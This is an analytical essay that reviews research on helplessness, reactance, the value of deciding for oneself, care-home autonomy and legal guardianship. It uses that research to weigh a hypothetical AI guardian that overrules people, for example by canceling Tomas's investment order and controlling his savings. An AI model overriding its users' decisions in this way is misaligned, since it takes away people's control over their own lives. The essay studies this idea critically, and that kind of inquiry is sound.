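A kind guardian would not give people shocks, so it matters whether uncontrollable good events have the same effect as uncontrollable bad ones. Seligman and Maier originally expected them to. Experiments with students have had mixed results. In Tiggemann's *Noncontingent Success versus Noncontingent Failure and Learned Helplessness* (1981), 40 students performed a task involving a buzzer. Those who succeeded regardless of what they did were later worse at escaping the buzzer, and so were those who failed regardless. In the thesis *Learned Helplessness* (1975), Benson constantly praised people for their answers to unsolvable problems and found no helplessness.

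In 1978 Koller and Kaplan found that unearned success did some harm, but less than unearned failure. They suggested that people who keep failing rule out one idea after another, while people who keep succeeding have ruled out none and still have plenty to try. People whose every answer is right may also think they earned it, but Tomas would know that he hadn't.

Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, varied control and good fortune separately. Their 93 participants played an online game with three linked sliders. They could move two of the sliders, losing one point per move, and earned five points whenever the third was inside a green zone. During training, the sliders responded unreliably for some players, and some players had a wide green zone, which made scoring easier. In the test rounds, the sliders responded reliably for everyone.

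Players who had trained with unreliable sliders made about 4.6 fewer moves in the test than the other players. The width of the zone made no significant difference, so frequent rewards did not preserve their initiative. Players with a wide zone felt more in control than players with a narrow one, but they were worse at identifying which slider affected which. A guardian that makes life easy could similarly leave people feeling more in control but understanding less about how things work.

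Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, give a different explanation for why people stop trying. In their experiments, how often exploring paid off predicted whether people explored, but their sense of control did not. Either explanation suggests that Tomas might stop trying, because if his retirement is secure whatever he does, his efforts will rarely bring him anything he would not have had anyway.

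Lack of control over good events had a clearer effect in monkeys. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, raised infant rhesus monkeys in groups. "Master" monkeys could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats. Whenever a master obtained something, a yoked group received the same thing, although its own devices did nothing. The yoked monkeys were as well fed as the masters but later showed more fear of a mechanical toy robot and explored a playroom less.

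This experiment comes closer than the others to life under a generous guardian, and it lasted much longer than a laboratory session. However, Mineka and colleagues had only 20 monkeys in five groups of four, and monkeys that live together influence one another. The results may also apply mainly to the young. Tomas learned decades ago that his actions can change things, and he might keep that belief even if his money no longer depended on what he did. Reactance theory predicts that people who grow up under a guardian will hardly resent it, but the experiment suggests they could grow up timid.

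### How much people resent a command

Most of the recent experiments on reactance study the wording of messages. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 146 effects from 33 studies. Forceful wording produced more anger than mild wording (a correlation of r = 0.21), more negative thoughts (r = 0.17) and more reactance overall (r = 0.20). Stressing the benefits of following the advice rather than the risks of ignoring it made no significant difference.

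These effects are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for, so an r of 0.20 means that wording accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in reactance between people. Another way to see this is to convert the correlation into a difference between two equally large groups, measured in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 / 0.98 ≈ 0.41

If reactance follows a bell curve in both groups, a random reader of the forceful message would show more reactance than a random reader of the mild one about 61 percent of the time. If wording made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

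The effect on persuasion is probably smaller still. Persuasion had a correlation of −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. If forceful wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, the effect would be roughly 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University press article about the research, calls being too bossy "the fastest way to kill an initiative," a much stronger claim than these numbers support.

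The article also reports that reactance was greater when messages were text-only than when they used richer media such as video, and greater when messages concerned habits. Both conditions would apply to an AI system that sends Tomas curt written notices about things he does every day.

But Tomas cannot ignore a canceled order the way readers can ignore a bossy leaflet, so studies in which people really lose an option are closer to his case. In 1966 Brehm and colleagues found that people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. *Don't Tread on Me* cites a larger example from the United States, where underage college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. In both cases people could get around the restriction, by buying the record in a shop or getting beer from older friends.

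### Liking what one cannot change

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people react against a restriction if there is some chance of escaping it, but rationalize it, meaning they come to see it more favorably, if it is certain and permanent.

In the first study, 76 students read that experts considered lower speed limits in cities safer. A control group read nothing more. Another group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

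Students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favorably than the control group did (β = 0.26, p = .04). Students who thought it was only likely viewed it less favorably, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (β = −0.18, p = .06). Both effects came from students who drove often (β = 0.41 and −0.40). Those who seldom drove showed neither effect, presumably because they had little to lose.

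The second study addressed the objection that the students had simply concluded the law might be good because nobody seemed to oppose it. In this study, 258 American adults read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Both versions gave the same hints about whether the ban was sensible, but only the American ban would affect the participants.

Participants who read that the American ban was certain to take effect cared less about using a phone while driving than people who read about a ban that was certain in India. Those who read that the American ban was only likely cared more than the India group. This reactance appeared even when officials had only a "quite small" chance of voting the ban down, and it was not detectably different when they had a "reasonable" chance.

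Both studies were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Several results barely reached significance, and both studies concerned minor traffic rules that participants had only read about. Laurin later studied real changes. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered (she published her plan in advance). San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. The same shift occurred in Ontarians' views of a smoking ban and Americans' views of Donald Trump's presidency.

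The field studies make it more plausible that rationalization happens outside the laboratory. But they test a slightly different claim, since people knew these changes were coming and became more favorable toward them when they happened. Laurin also could not randomly assign people to live with or without a ban.

If these findings apply to guardians, people may like a guardian more when they cannot get rid of it. Hinton's unfireable AI mother could be more popular than an assistant that people can dismiss. If so, offering an appeal could backfire. If Tomas knows that the system reinstates 2 percent of canceled orders, he has a reason to stay angry about every cancellation. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, users protested, and the company brought it back. The helplessness experiments suggest that an appeal is still worth having, because it gives Tomas a reason to keep trying.

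If Tomas sincerely judges that the system is right to control his savings, he endorses it by definition, whatever caused him to think so. Coming to terms with what one cannot change is often sensible, and he may well be happier for it. But his approval is not evidence of whether the system is good for him. In the experiments, people's approval of the same speed limit depended on whether it was certain to pass, even though its merits had not changed.

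One test would be to give people a way out and see whether they still approve. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons expect that many would not. Writing during the Arab Spring, they suggest that people may rationalize a regime's actions while it seems permanent, then turn against it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen. Support for a guardian might collapse in the same way if another country managed to switch its guardian off.

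Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons also doubt that people will rationalize every restriction. Some may be too sudden or too abhorrent, such as a government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages from now on. People might also fail to rationalize an AI taking over everyone's money and medical care in a single week, but if it took over a little each year, they might rationalize each step.

### The price of deciding

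Tomas could dislike losing a decision and still think the money made up for it. Economists have measured how much people will give up to decide for themselves. But people also keep decisions because they expect to decide better than anyone else, so an experiment has to separate this expectation from the wish to decide for themselves.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler, in *The Control Premium* (2014), had participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked them how likely each was to succeed. Someone who cared only about money would always bet on the person with the better chance. Based on their own estimates, participants would then have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. Overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because the 56.4 percent figure already reflects how likely participants thought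 they were to succeed.

On average, participants were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to keep control. Suppose the prize is $20, and Tomas gives himself a 60 percent chance of success and his partner a 65 percent chance. Backing his partner is worth $13 on average and backing himself is worth $12, so he gives up about 8 percent if he backs himself. Pride may explain some of this, since betting against oneself is a little humiliating even when it is the better bet.

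In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz let each participant either make a decision about a project or leave it to someone else. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely but cost the decider money. The participant had to state the minimum effort the other person would have to put in for her to hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her, and each was a gamble with known odds and prizes.

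Later the experimenters offered participants the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to them. If participants had cared only about money, they would have valued the gambles equally. On average, they valued the gamble that came from giving up the decision 16.7 percent more, which is how much extra they had demanded before they would let someone else decide.

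The two experiments give similar figures. Someone who behaved like the average participant would keep a decision worth $100 to them unless another person could make it worth between $109 and $118. A superior agent could often do better than that. People value deciding for its own sake, but this evidence suggests that many would hand over a decision to a good enough agent.

However, participants who gave up a decision did so voluntarily, at a price they had accepted, and they gave up only one decision at a time. Tomas might sell one evening a week for $100 but refuse to sell all seven for $700, because he would have no evenings left.

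In *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (2008), Patall, Cooper and Robinson combined 41 studies and found that people who had some choice were more interested in the task, tried harder and performed better. Choice raised interest by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in adults than in children, and strongest when the choices had no bearing on what people were supposed to learn, such as the color of their pen.

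This suggests that a guardian could keep people fairly motivated by letting them make small choices, such as which pen to use, while it made the important decisions. But these experiments mostly measured how people felt and performed on a single task, so they don't show whether people would still care about such small choices after ten years of making no others.

### Short experiments and a permanent guardian

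A yoked group receives the same outcomes as the group that has control. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves untested the main argument for a guardian, which is that people would get better outcomes than they could manage themselves. The helplessness experiments can show that losing control is harmful, but not whether a comfortable retirement would make up for that harm to Tomas. The experiments on the price of deciding do ask people to trade control against better outcomes, but only for small sums.

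The losses of control were also brief. Hew and Bramley's participants trained for three rounds of 75 seconds each, and the whole session took about 20 minutes. Experiments this short cannot show whether small losses add up over the years or whether people get used to them.

Hiroto and Seligman said they did not know whether any helplessness in their students lasted outside the laboratory. Abramson and colleagues think it usually doesn't, because the experimenter explains at the end that the problems had no solution. Students can then blame the psychologist and stop wondering whether they are stupid. Permanent guardianship would never end with such an explanation.

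The students had lost control of a noise, but they could still leave. Hiroto and Seligman let them hear the tone beforehand and decide whether to take part, and two women refused. Being free to leave could have made those who stayed more patient than someone whose guardian will still be there next year. But if Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons are right, it might instead have made them less willing to come to terms with losing control.

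## Studies of older adults in residential care

Care home staff decide when many residents get up, what they eat and how often they bathe, and this can go on for years. Most staff are competent and mean well, so few other adults live in conditions as close to the arrangement Hinton describes. Since the 1970s, researchers have run experiments that gave some residents more decisions to make than others. The comparison with an AI guardian is imperfect because residents are usually old and ill, and staff are usually short of time. But the residents lived under someone else's care, unlike Hiroto and Seligman's students, who went home the same day.

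### Two floors of a nursing home

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing home residents are in poor condition partly because they have almost nothing to decide. If so, giving them decisions to make might reverse some of the damage. They tested this in a Connecticut nursing home, on two floors whose residents seemed similar.

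The home's administrator held a meeting on each floor, telling fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves and second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. *Flipping Patients and Frames* reports that fourth-floor residents could decide how to arrange their furniture, and Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) reports that they could also decide where to meet their guests and what activities to do. They could each pick a plant to look after and choose which of two evenings to see a film. Second-floor residents got plants too, but the nurses handed these out and watered them, and the staff told each resident which evening to see the film.

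Both floors therefore received much the same things and differed mainly in who controlled them. The yoked experiments with dogs and students had the same logic, but here the guardian was friendly and what the residents received was pleasant.

Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active than the others and had a greater sense of well-being. On overall ratings, 93 percent of them had improved, compared with 21 percent on the second floor. When the researchers held a contest to guess how many jelly beans were in a jar, ten people from the fourth floor entered and only one from the second.

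Happiness changed less. About half the residents answered the question about happiness. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* reports that their average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The two changes differed by about half a point on an 8-point scale.

Langer and Rodin did not include a group that heard neither message. Their results could therefore mean that responsibility helped the fourth-floor residents, or that hearing the staff would take care of everything harmed the second-floor residents. Only the second explanation would be direct evidence against having a guardian.

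Banziger and Roush later ran a similar experiment with 40 residents of an Ohio nursing home and included the missing control group. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, one group heard a message about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder at their window. Another group heard "your happiness is our responsibility," and the control group heard no message.

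On a 7-point scale, the average happiness of residents with bird feeders rose from 4.07 to 5.42. Average happiness barely changed among residents who were told that the staff were responsible for their happiness (3.61 to 3.69) and among those who were told nothing (3.83 to 3.67). So the reassuring message did no detectable harm. Perhaps residents already had that impression from daily life in a care home.

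The staff's ratings of the same residents rose by 1.57 points for those with bird feeders but by 1.75 points for those who were told nothing. Something other than the experiment had evidently made the staff more generous, which is a reason for caution about such ratings. Langer and Rodin also relied heavily on nurses' ratings, although their nurses did not know what the experiment was testing.

### The mortality result and its correction

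Rodin and Langer returned to the Connecticut home after 18 months and published their findings in 1977. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favorably, and fewer of those residents had died. Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, reports that 7 of 47 residents on the fourth floor had died (15 percent), compared with 13 of 44 on the second floor (30 percent).

This result made the experiment famous. If a plant and a short speech could halve the death rate, a guardian that made every decision for its wards might cause many of them to die sooner.

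But Rodin and Langer had miscalculated. They reported a z-score of 3.14, meaning that the difference in mortality was 3.14 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Researchers conventionally treat a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant, because it would occur only 5 percent of the time if there were no real effect. In 1978 Rodin and Langer published an erratum that reduced their figure to about 1.74 (p = .08). Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes the erratum's conclusion that the outcome is "only marginally significant" and needs a more cautious interpretation. Green ran a more common test, a chi-square, on the raw numbers and did not find a significant difference either.

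Twenty residents died in all. If the death rates on the two floors had been equal, about ten of the deaths would have been on the fourth floor. There were seven, so the famous result depends on a difference of about three deaths.

The experiment was too small to support Hall's conclusion that the plants had no true effect on mortality. It could easily have missed even a large effect, and the data are compatible with both a substantial benefit and none.

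Few people noticed the correction. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study by other scholars and six of the erratum, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for the care industry. Harvard Magazine still presented the longer lives as fact in 2010. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, published in August 2026, still credits Langer and Rodin with demonstrating health benefits.

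*Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (2025) followed a national sample for 12 years and also found lower mortality among people with a stronger sense of control, even after adjusting for age and other factors. When people's sense of control changed, their risk of death changed with it, and the paper calls this link causal. But a person who develops heart failure will probably feel less in control and also be more likely to die, so illness could explain much of the pattern. The participants were also not care home residents, and feeling in control is different from having nobody who can overrule you.

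### The trouble with assigning whole floors

Langer and Rodin chose at random which message each floor would hear. Everyone on a floor heard the same message because neighbors talk and would have discovered that the administrator was telling people different things. However, this means that any other difference between the floors could have produced the results. Hall suggests that one floor may have had more sunlight or kinder nurses, or that fitter residents may have lived higher up because they could manage the stairs.

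Such differences can affect who survives. *Mortality in nursing home residents*, which followed 690 residents for three years, found higher death rates among people who were older, had more illnesses or severe dementia, or needed more help with daily tasks. Death rates were also higher on wards with more residents. Langer and Rodin picked floors that looked alike, but they could not have matched them on everything.

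The usual statistics also assume that each resident is a separate piece of evidence. People on the same floor share nurses, meals and infections, so their outcomes tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by calculating the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people on each floor and ρ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how alike people on the same floor are. With about 45 residents per floor and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.05 = 3.2. The 91 residents would then be worth about as much as 28 unrelated people, and the corrected z-score would shrink from 1.74 to about 1. The 0.05 is only an illustration. With one floor for each message, nobody can work out the true figure.

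This problem is worse for the deaths than for the findings on mood and activity, because deaths have no earlier measurement to compare with. The researchers measured happiness before and after the meetings, so a floor that had always been more cheerful would not mislead them. Some other change on one floor during those weeks, such as the arrival of a popular nurse, would still mislead them.

### Visits that residents could schedule

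In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz randomly assigned individual residents of a retirement home to four groups. College students visited three of the groups over about two months. Residents in the first group decided when the student would come and how long the visit would last. Those in the second had no say but knew the schedule in advance, and those in the third received visits at random times. The fourth group had no visitors. Schulz matched the visits so that the three visited groups got about the same amount of company.

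Residents who controlled the visits were healthier, more active and in better spirits afterwards than residents whose visitors came at random or not at all. But residents who merely knew when to expect their visitor did about as well as those in control.

Residents who scheduled visits also knew when they would happen, so control may have helped them only because it made their week predictable. If so, a guardian could provide much of the benefit by announcing its decisions well in advance and sticking to them. Tomas might be less upset about his canceled order if he had known for a year that the system blocks all restaurant investments.

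Each group in Schulz's experiment had only about ten people. With groups that small, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was around 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. It could therefore have missed a considerable advantage of control over predictability. The experiment also used visits from a friendly student, which nearly everyone wants. Knowing about an event in advance may not be much comfort when the event is unwelcome, such as a guardian selling one's house.

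Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended, and reported in 1978 that the benefits had not lasted. Residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined sharply. Residents who had random visits or none, and so had gained little, had stayed about the same.

The random group had also lost its visitors, so losing company probably does not fully explain the decline. The residents who declined had lost something that was doing them good. Because the groups were so small, some of the original gain may also have been due to chance, in which case part of the decline was only a return to normal. Residents who could only predict their visits declined too, so the decline does not show that losing control is especially harmful.

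To account for the benefit that nurses still saw in Connecticut after 18 months, Schulz and Hanusa drew on the theory of Abramson and colleagues that people's reactions depend on how they explain what happens to them. Langer and Rodin's residents were told that they were capable of running their own lives, which remained true after the researchers left. Schulz's residents could attribute their good fortune only to a student who would soon stop coming. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, and the flaw of assigning whole floors also affects the Connecticut follow-up.

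The results are a reason to be careful about giving people control temporarily. If a guardian gave people back some decisions to test whether they had given up, and then took those decisions away, the test might harm them. A trial period in which people could overrule the guardian would carry the same risk if they later lost that power.

This finding is also a little worrying for the first generation under an AI guardian, because most adults have been making their own decisions for decades, whereas Schulz's residents had enjoyed their arrangement for only two months before losing it. But the residents got nothing in return for what they lost, and a good guardian would presumably give people something.

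### How help produces dependence

Suppose that Ruth, the widow with the fruit trees, is now 88 and lives in a care home. She needs six minutes to button her cardigan, and a nurse can do it in 20 seconds. The nurse has eleven other people to dress before breakfast and can see that Ruth is struggling, so the nurse does up the buttons. If this happens every morning, Ruth may eventually be unable to button a cardigan, even though nobody has been unkind or incompetent.

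Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested something similar in 1982 with a simple jigsaw puzzle. They randomly assigned nursing home residents to different kinds of practice session. In some, a researcher helped the resident put the pieces together, and in others the researcher only offered encouragement. When the residents later did a puzzle by themselves, those who had been encouraged were better and faster than before, while those who had been helped were worse.

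Residents who got help had less practice, which could explain why they improved less than the others. It is harder to explain why they did worse than at the start. They may have taken the help as a sign that they couldn't do the puzzle and so tried less hard. Because Avorn and Langer assigned individuals at random, this study is better evidence about cause than the comparison of two floors. But it covered one small task over a short period, and nobody had asked whether the residents cared about jigsaw puzzles.

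From the 1970s on, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed ordinary care in care homes, recording what each resident did and how the people nearby responded. Staff usually responded at once with help and attention when residents waited to be washed or dressed, but mostly ignored residents who washed or dressed themselves. Baltes called these patterns the dependency-support script and the independence-ignore script.

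For a lonely resident, this makes dependence worthwhile. If Ruth buttons her own cardigan, she does it alone. If she sits and waits, a nurse comes over and chats with her. Baltes therefore thought that much dependence in care homes differs from learned helplessness. A helpless person has learned that nothing she does matters, while Ruth has learned that doing less brings her company. In the notation that Maier and Seligman used for control,

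P(company | she waits) > P(company | she dresses herself).

So Ruth has some control over the staff, the same kind that Hinton's baby has over its mother. She gets what she needs by showing that she cannot manage. Babies grow out of this because their parents are delighted when they learn to dress themselves, but hardly anyone in the care homes Baltes studied responded that way when Ruth dressed herself.

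Observation alone can't show that the staff caused the dependence, because nurses may pay more attention to residents who really need help. But Baltes and her colleagues later trained staff to encourage residents to do things for themselves, and the residents became more independent. This suggests that at least some of them had been able to do more all along.

Together, these studies suggest how a kind guardian could make people less capable without forbidding them anything. When the guardian notices that they find a task hard, it cheerfully does the task for them. They then practice less, begin to doubt that they can do it, and find that they get more attention when they don't try. Because they welcome each act of help, a survey at any point would probably find them satisfied. By the time someone asks whether they would like to do more for themselves, they may no longer be able to.

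An AI guardian would at least not be in a hurry. It could wait six minutes for the cardigan, or spend an hour encouraging someone through a tax return, but whether it did would depend on its aims. If it aimed to relieve people's difficulties as quickly as possible, it would behave like the busy nurse, and could do so in every part of their lives.

### Autonomy and well-being across many homes

The experiments are few, small and mostly old. Questionnaires provide more evidence. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 reports with 2,668 participants. Autonomy correlated with residents' well-being at 0.33 across the 18 studies that measured it. Being controlled, which eight studies measured, correlated with well-being at −0.16.

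A correlation of 0.33 is fairly large for psychology, but it means autonomy accounts for only about 11 percent of the differences in well-being between residents. Being controlled accounts for less than 3 percent. The link between autonomy and well-being was similar for men and women, at different ages and in the six countries covered. Being controlled was linked to worse mental well-being (−0.28) but not to physical well-being (0.02), and the link was weaker in groups with more women.

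Residents who felt more autonomous were also more willing to rely on the staff (a correlation of 0.39). People might therefore accept a guardian's help more readily if it respects their choices. Self-determination theory predicts this, since it distinguishes autonomy from independence.

However, the meta-analysis used broad definitions. Its autonomy results came most often from scales of "basic psychological need satisfaction", which also measure whether people feel capable and close to others. Residents who feel this way would be expected to do well. In studies that measured more specifically whether residents felt heard and respected, the correlation was 0.26.

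The measures of being controlled match guardianship even less well. They included amotivation, a general lack of drive that is hard to distinguish from depression. Amotivation and the frustration of psychological needs had the clearest links with poor well-being. Acting because of outside pressure, which is closer to what a guardian might impose, had a correlation of only −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures therefore provide little evidence about how residents react when somebody overrules a particular decision.

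Correlations also do not establish what causes what. Autonomy may make residents happier, but depressed residents may feel they have no say even when they have as much as everyone else. Mentally sharp residents may be happier and also get more freedom because the staff trust them. Well-run homes may offer more choice along with better food and more nurses, and residents may be happier because of the food and the nurses. Each of these could produce a correlation of 0.33, and they could all be true at once.

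*Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms* (Majchrowicz, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 322 residents of three care facilities in Poland and three in Slovakia. The Slovak residents reported much more influence over their daily routine and their care. They were also more satisfied with their lives (23.3 compared with 20.0 on a scale from 5 to 35) and had fewer depressive symptoms (5.5 compared with 7.3 out of 15). But they also rated their living conditions, their safety and the availability of staff more highly, so it is hard to tell whether they were happier because they had more choice or because their homes were better in other ways.

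Randomized trials could settle the matter, but Bradshaw and colleagues found only two in care homes that fit their criteria. Programs built around autonomy reduced residents' anxiety in one trial and increased their physical activity in the other. Both results point in the expected direction, but the trials' methods differed too much for the results to be combined. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes a larger change, in which homes became more homelike and let residents direct more of their own routine. Harmful health events became less common afterwards, but the homes had changed their physical layout as well as their rules, so it is again unclear how much of the improvement came from giving residents control.

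### What residents want to decide

Many of the choices that residents care about are small. In the interviews that Bradshaw and colleagues collected, residents wanted to make their own beds, arrange their own closets and have staff knock before coming in. One complained of "being controlled around the clock," and another said that some people had to go to bed at six in the evening.

Residents want to decide important things as well as small ones. Schweighart, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, reviewed 51 studies and found that residents wanted a say in which doctor they saw, what treatment they would get at the end of their lives, and whether they could leave the home altogether. One resident was delighted to have a key and sometimes came back around midnight.

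Residents differ a great deal in how much they want to decide. Schweighart and colleagues report that some want to make every decision about their care, many want their relatives to have a say, and others would rather leave the final decision to the staff or a doctor. Some of the residents in Bradshaw and colleagues' review were glad to have given up cooking. One said of being dependent, "that is a feeling of safety." These residents seem to endorse being looked after, at least in the matters they have chosen to hand over.

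Researchers in one of the reviewed studies found that some residents kept quiet about poor treatment because they depended on the staff and feared being disliked or seen as whiners. A manager counting complaints could not tell these residents apart from those who felt safe. An AI guardian would have the same difficulty if people believed it might treat them worse for objecting.

Residents' satisfaction may also depend on how they came to live in the home. In another study in the same review, every resident who reported being satisfied had taken part in the decision to move in. Having a say may have made them more content. But people who can still take part in the decision are probably healthier than people whose families have to decide for them, and they may have chosen better homes.

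## Adults under legal guardianship or involuntary treatment

Most care home residents keep the legal right to refuse a bath or move out, even if they are too frail or too polite to use it. Some adults lose rights like these altogether. A court can appoint a guardian to make decisions for them, or doctors can hold and treat them in a psychiatric hospital against their will. In both cases someone overrules them, supposedly for their own good, and they cannot simply dismiss that person. (Doctors also detain people to protect others, which is not paternalism, and the main studies include both kinds of patient.)

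### What a legal guardian can decide

If a court appoints a woman as legal guardian of her mother, who has dementia, the daughter may be able to consent to an operation on her mother's behalf or sell her mother's house. *Applying a Bill of Rights for People Under Guardianship in Rural Areas* (Teaster and Shealy, 2023) mentions both powers. *New federal research examines guardianships of people with intellectual developmental disabilities* (National Council on Disability, 2019) lists other rights that Americans can lose under guardianship, including the rights to vote, marry, work, drive and choose their friends. Under a *plenary* guardianship, the guardian makes the decisions in most areas of life.

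Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concerns people's right to make legally valid decisions. The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets the article as requiring countries to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which people make their own decisions with help. *Between the convention and conventional practice* describes trustees who help the person make decisions and carry them out, while the person controls who helps, how they help and what the final decision is. Spain revised its civil law to follow this approach in 2021.

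According to *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons*, the committee says that nobody may take away a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision. It also says that nobody may appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, or make decisions based on the person's "objective best interests" instead of their will and preferences. Hinton's AI mother would probably break all of these rules.

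An AI system could, however, act as a supporter. It could go through the restaurant's accounts with Tomas, tell him that he will probably lose his $60,000, and still carry out his order. He would then have to live with his mistakes. This arrangement is harder to imagine for someone with advanced dementia, who may be unable to express any preference.

### How people fare under guardianship

Despite decades of experience with guardianship, there is surprisingly little evidence on whether it is good or bad for people. Some of the evidence comes from interviews. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* describes research by Werner and Chabany on parents who had become legal guardians of their adult children. The parents mostly carried on as before and did not clearly separate guardianship from parenting. People under guardianship often went along with their guardians' decisions, though the guardians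 sometimes took their power too far. People who have always obeyed their parents may comply without ever having considered whether they endorse the arrangement.

The largest comparisons of people with and without guardians come from National Core Indicators, a survey program run with state agencies that serve Americans with intellectual and developmental disabilities. *What Do NCI Data Tell Us About People With IDD* (2021) reports that 53.4 percent of the people surveyed in 2018–19 had a guardian. Those with guardians were less likely than the others to make several kinds of decisions for themselves.

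| Decision | People with a guardian | People without a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Where to live | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Whom to live with | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| Daily schedule | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| What to buy with spending money | 86.7% | 94.1% |

The gap is more than 20 percentage points for the two housing decisions but less than 10 for the everyday ones. Guardians apparently let most people make small decisions themselves.

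*How is guardianship status related to employment status for people with IDD?* (Nye-Lengerman, Narby and Pettingell, 2017) found that people with guardians were also significantly less likely to have a paid job. One possible reason is that their service plans are less likely to include a goal of employment, and without that goal they get no help finding work. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* summarizes another analysis of the same survey program, by Nord and colleagues, which found that the odds of having such a goal were 25 percent lower for people with guardians. If 40 percent of people without guardians had the goal, for example, about 33 percent of otherwise similar people with guardians would have it.

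None of this shows that guardians make people worse off, because courts appoint guardians for people who already have trouble managing. Comparing Ruth at 88 with a healthy neighbor of the same age would make it look as though guardians caused dementia. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as the severity of a disability, but a judge also sees things that surveys don't record, such as a son who keeps emptying his mother's bank account. The table also shows that people with guardians make fewer decisions, but a guardian's job is to make decisions for someone, so this is weak evidence about whether they are happier or healthier.

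The share of survey respondents with guardians ranged from 14.6 percent in one state to 86.4 percent in another. Disabilities surely don't vary that much between states, so many people must have guardians mainly because of where they live. Researchers could use this variation to compare similar people in states with high and low rates of guardianship, although those states may also differ in the services they provide.

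The evidence on health is even thinner. Teaster and Shealy examined every new adult guardianship in one rural Virginia jurisdiction over three years, and no guardian's report mentioned any improvement in the person's mental or physical health. Dementia was among the most common disabilities, which may partly explain this, since people with dementia rarely improve. Swenson (2020), in *Patterns of Court Monitoring of Guardianship Practice in Iowa*, found that in more than half of a random sample of open cases, the guardian had at some point failed to file the required medical paperwork on time. About 28 percent of the cases had lasted more than ten years, so courts may go a long time without knowing how someone is doing.

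Supported decision-making has not yet had a good test either. *Supported Decision Making in South America* describes a pilot in Bogotá from 2015 to 2016 with 23 adults, 12 with intellectual disabilities and 11 with psychosocial disabilities. The team visited participants at home to learn how each communicated and where they needed support. Participants and their families then identified people who could help them, and participants made life plans. Such a project can show that the method is workable, but with 23 participants, each getting individual attention from a research team, it cannot show whether people do better with supporters than with guardians.

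### The "thank you" theory

The evidence on involuntary psychiatric treatment is better, because researchers can question patients soon after someone has overruled them and again once they are home. Under what the psychiatrist Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory, patients who refuse treatment will later be grateful that doctors treated them anyway. Defenders of a strict AI guardian could make the same prediction about Tomas.

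Gardner and colleagues (1999) tested the theory in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 62 percent of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of the 64 patients who had first said they did not need to be in a hospital, 33 (52 percent) now said they had needed it. Of the 198 who had first said they needed it, only 9 now said they had not. If the answers had merely been unreliable, about as many patients should have changed their answers in each direction.

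Half of the doubters later decided that they had needed the hospital, which seems to support the theory, but many doubters had entered it voluntarily, perhaps to please their families. Among those whom doctors had committed against their will, the patients who most resemble Tomas, 61 percent still thought afterwards that they had not needed it.

Even patients who changed their minds about needing the hospital did not seem to become grateful. On average, patients felt they had been coerced just as much as they had at admission, and they rated the fairness of the process no higher. In one way this is unsurprising, since a good outcome doesn't change whether someone forced you into an ambulance. But patients' reports of how they had felt about being admitted didn't become more positive either. Gardner and colleagues compare this with other ordeals at the hands of someone unjust or disrespectful,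 where we may believe the experience made us stronger without thanking the person responsible.

*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, found that about two thirds of involuntary patients recognized at discharge that they had needed the hospital, but only a little over a third said they were pleased to have been admitted.

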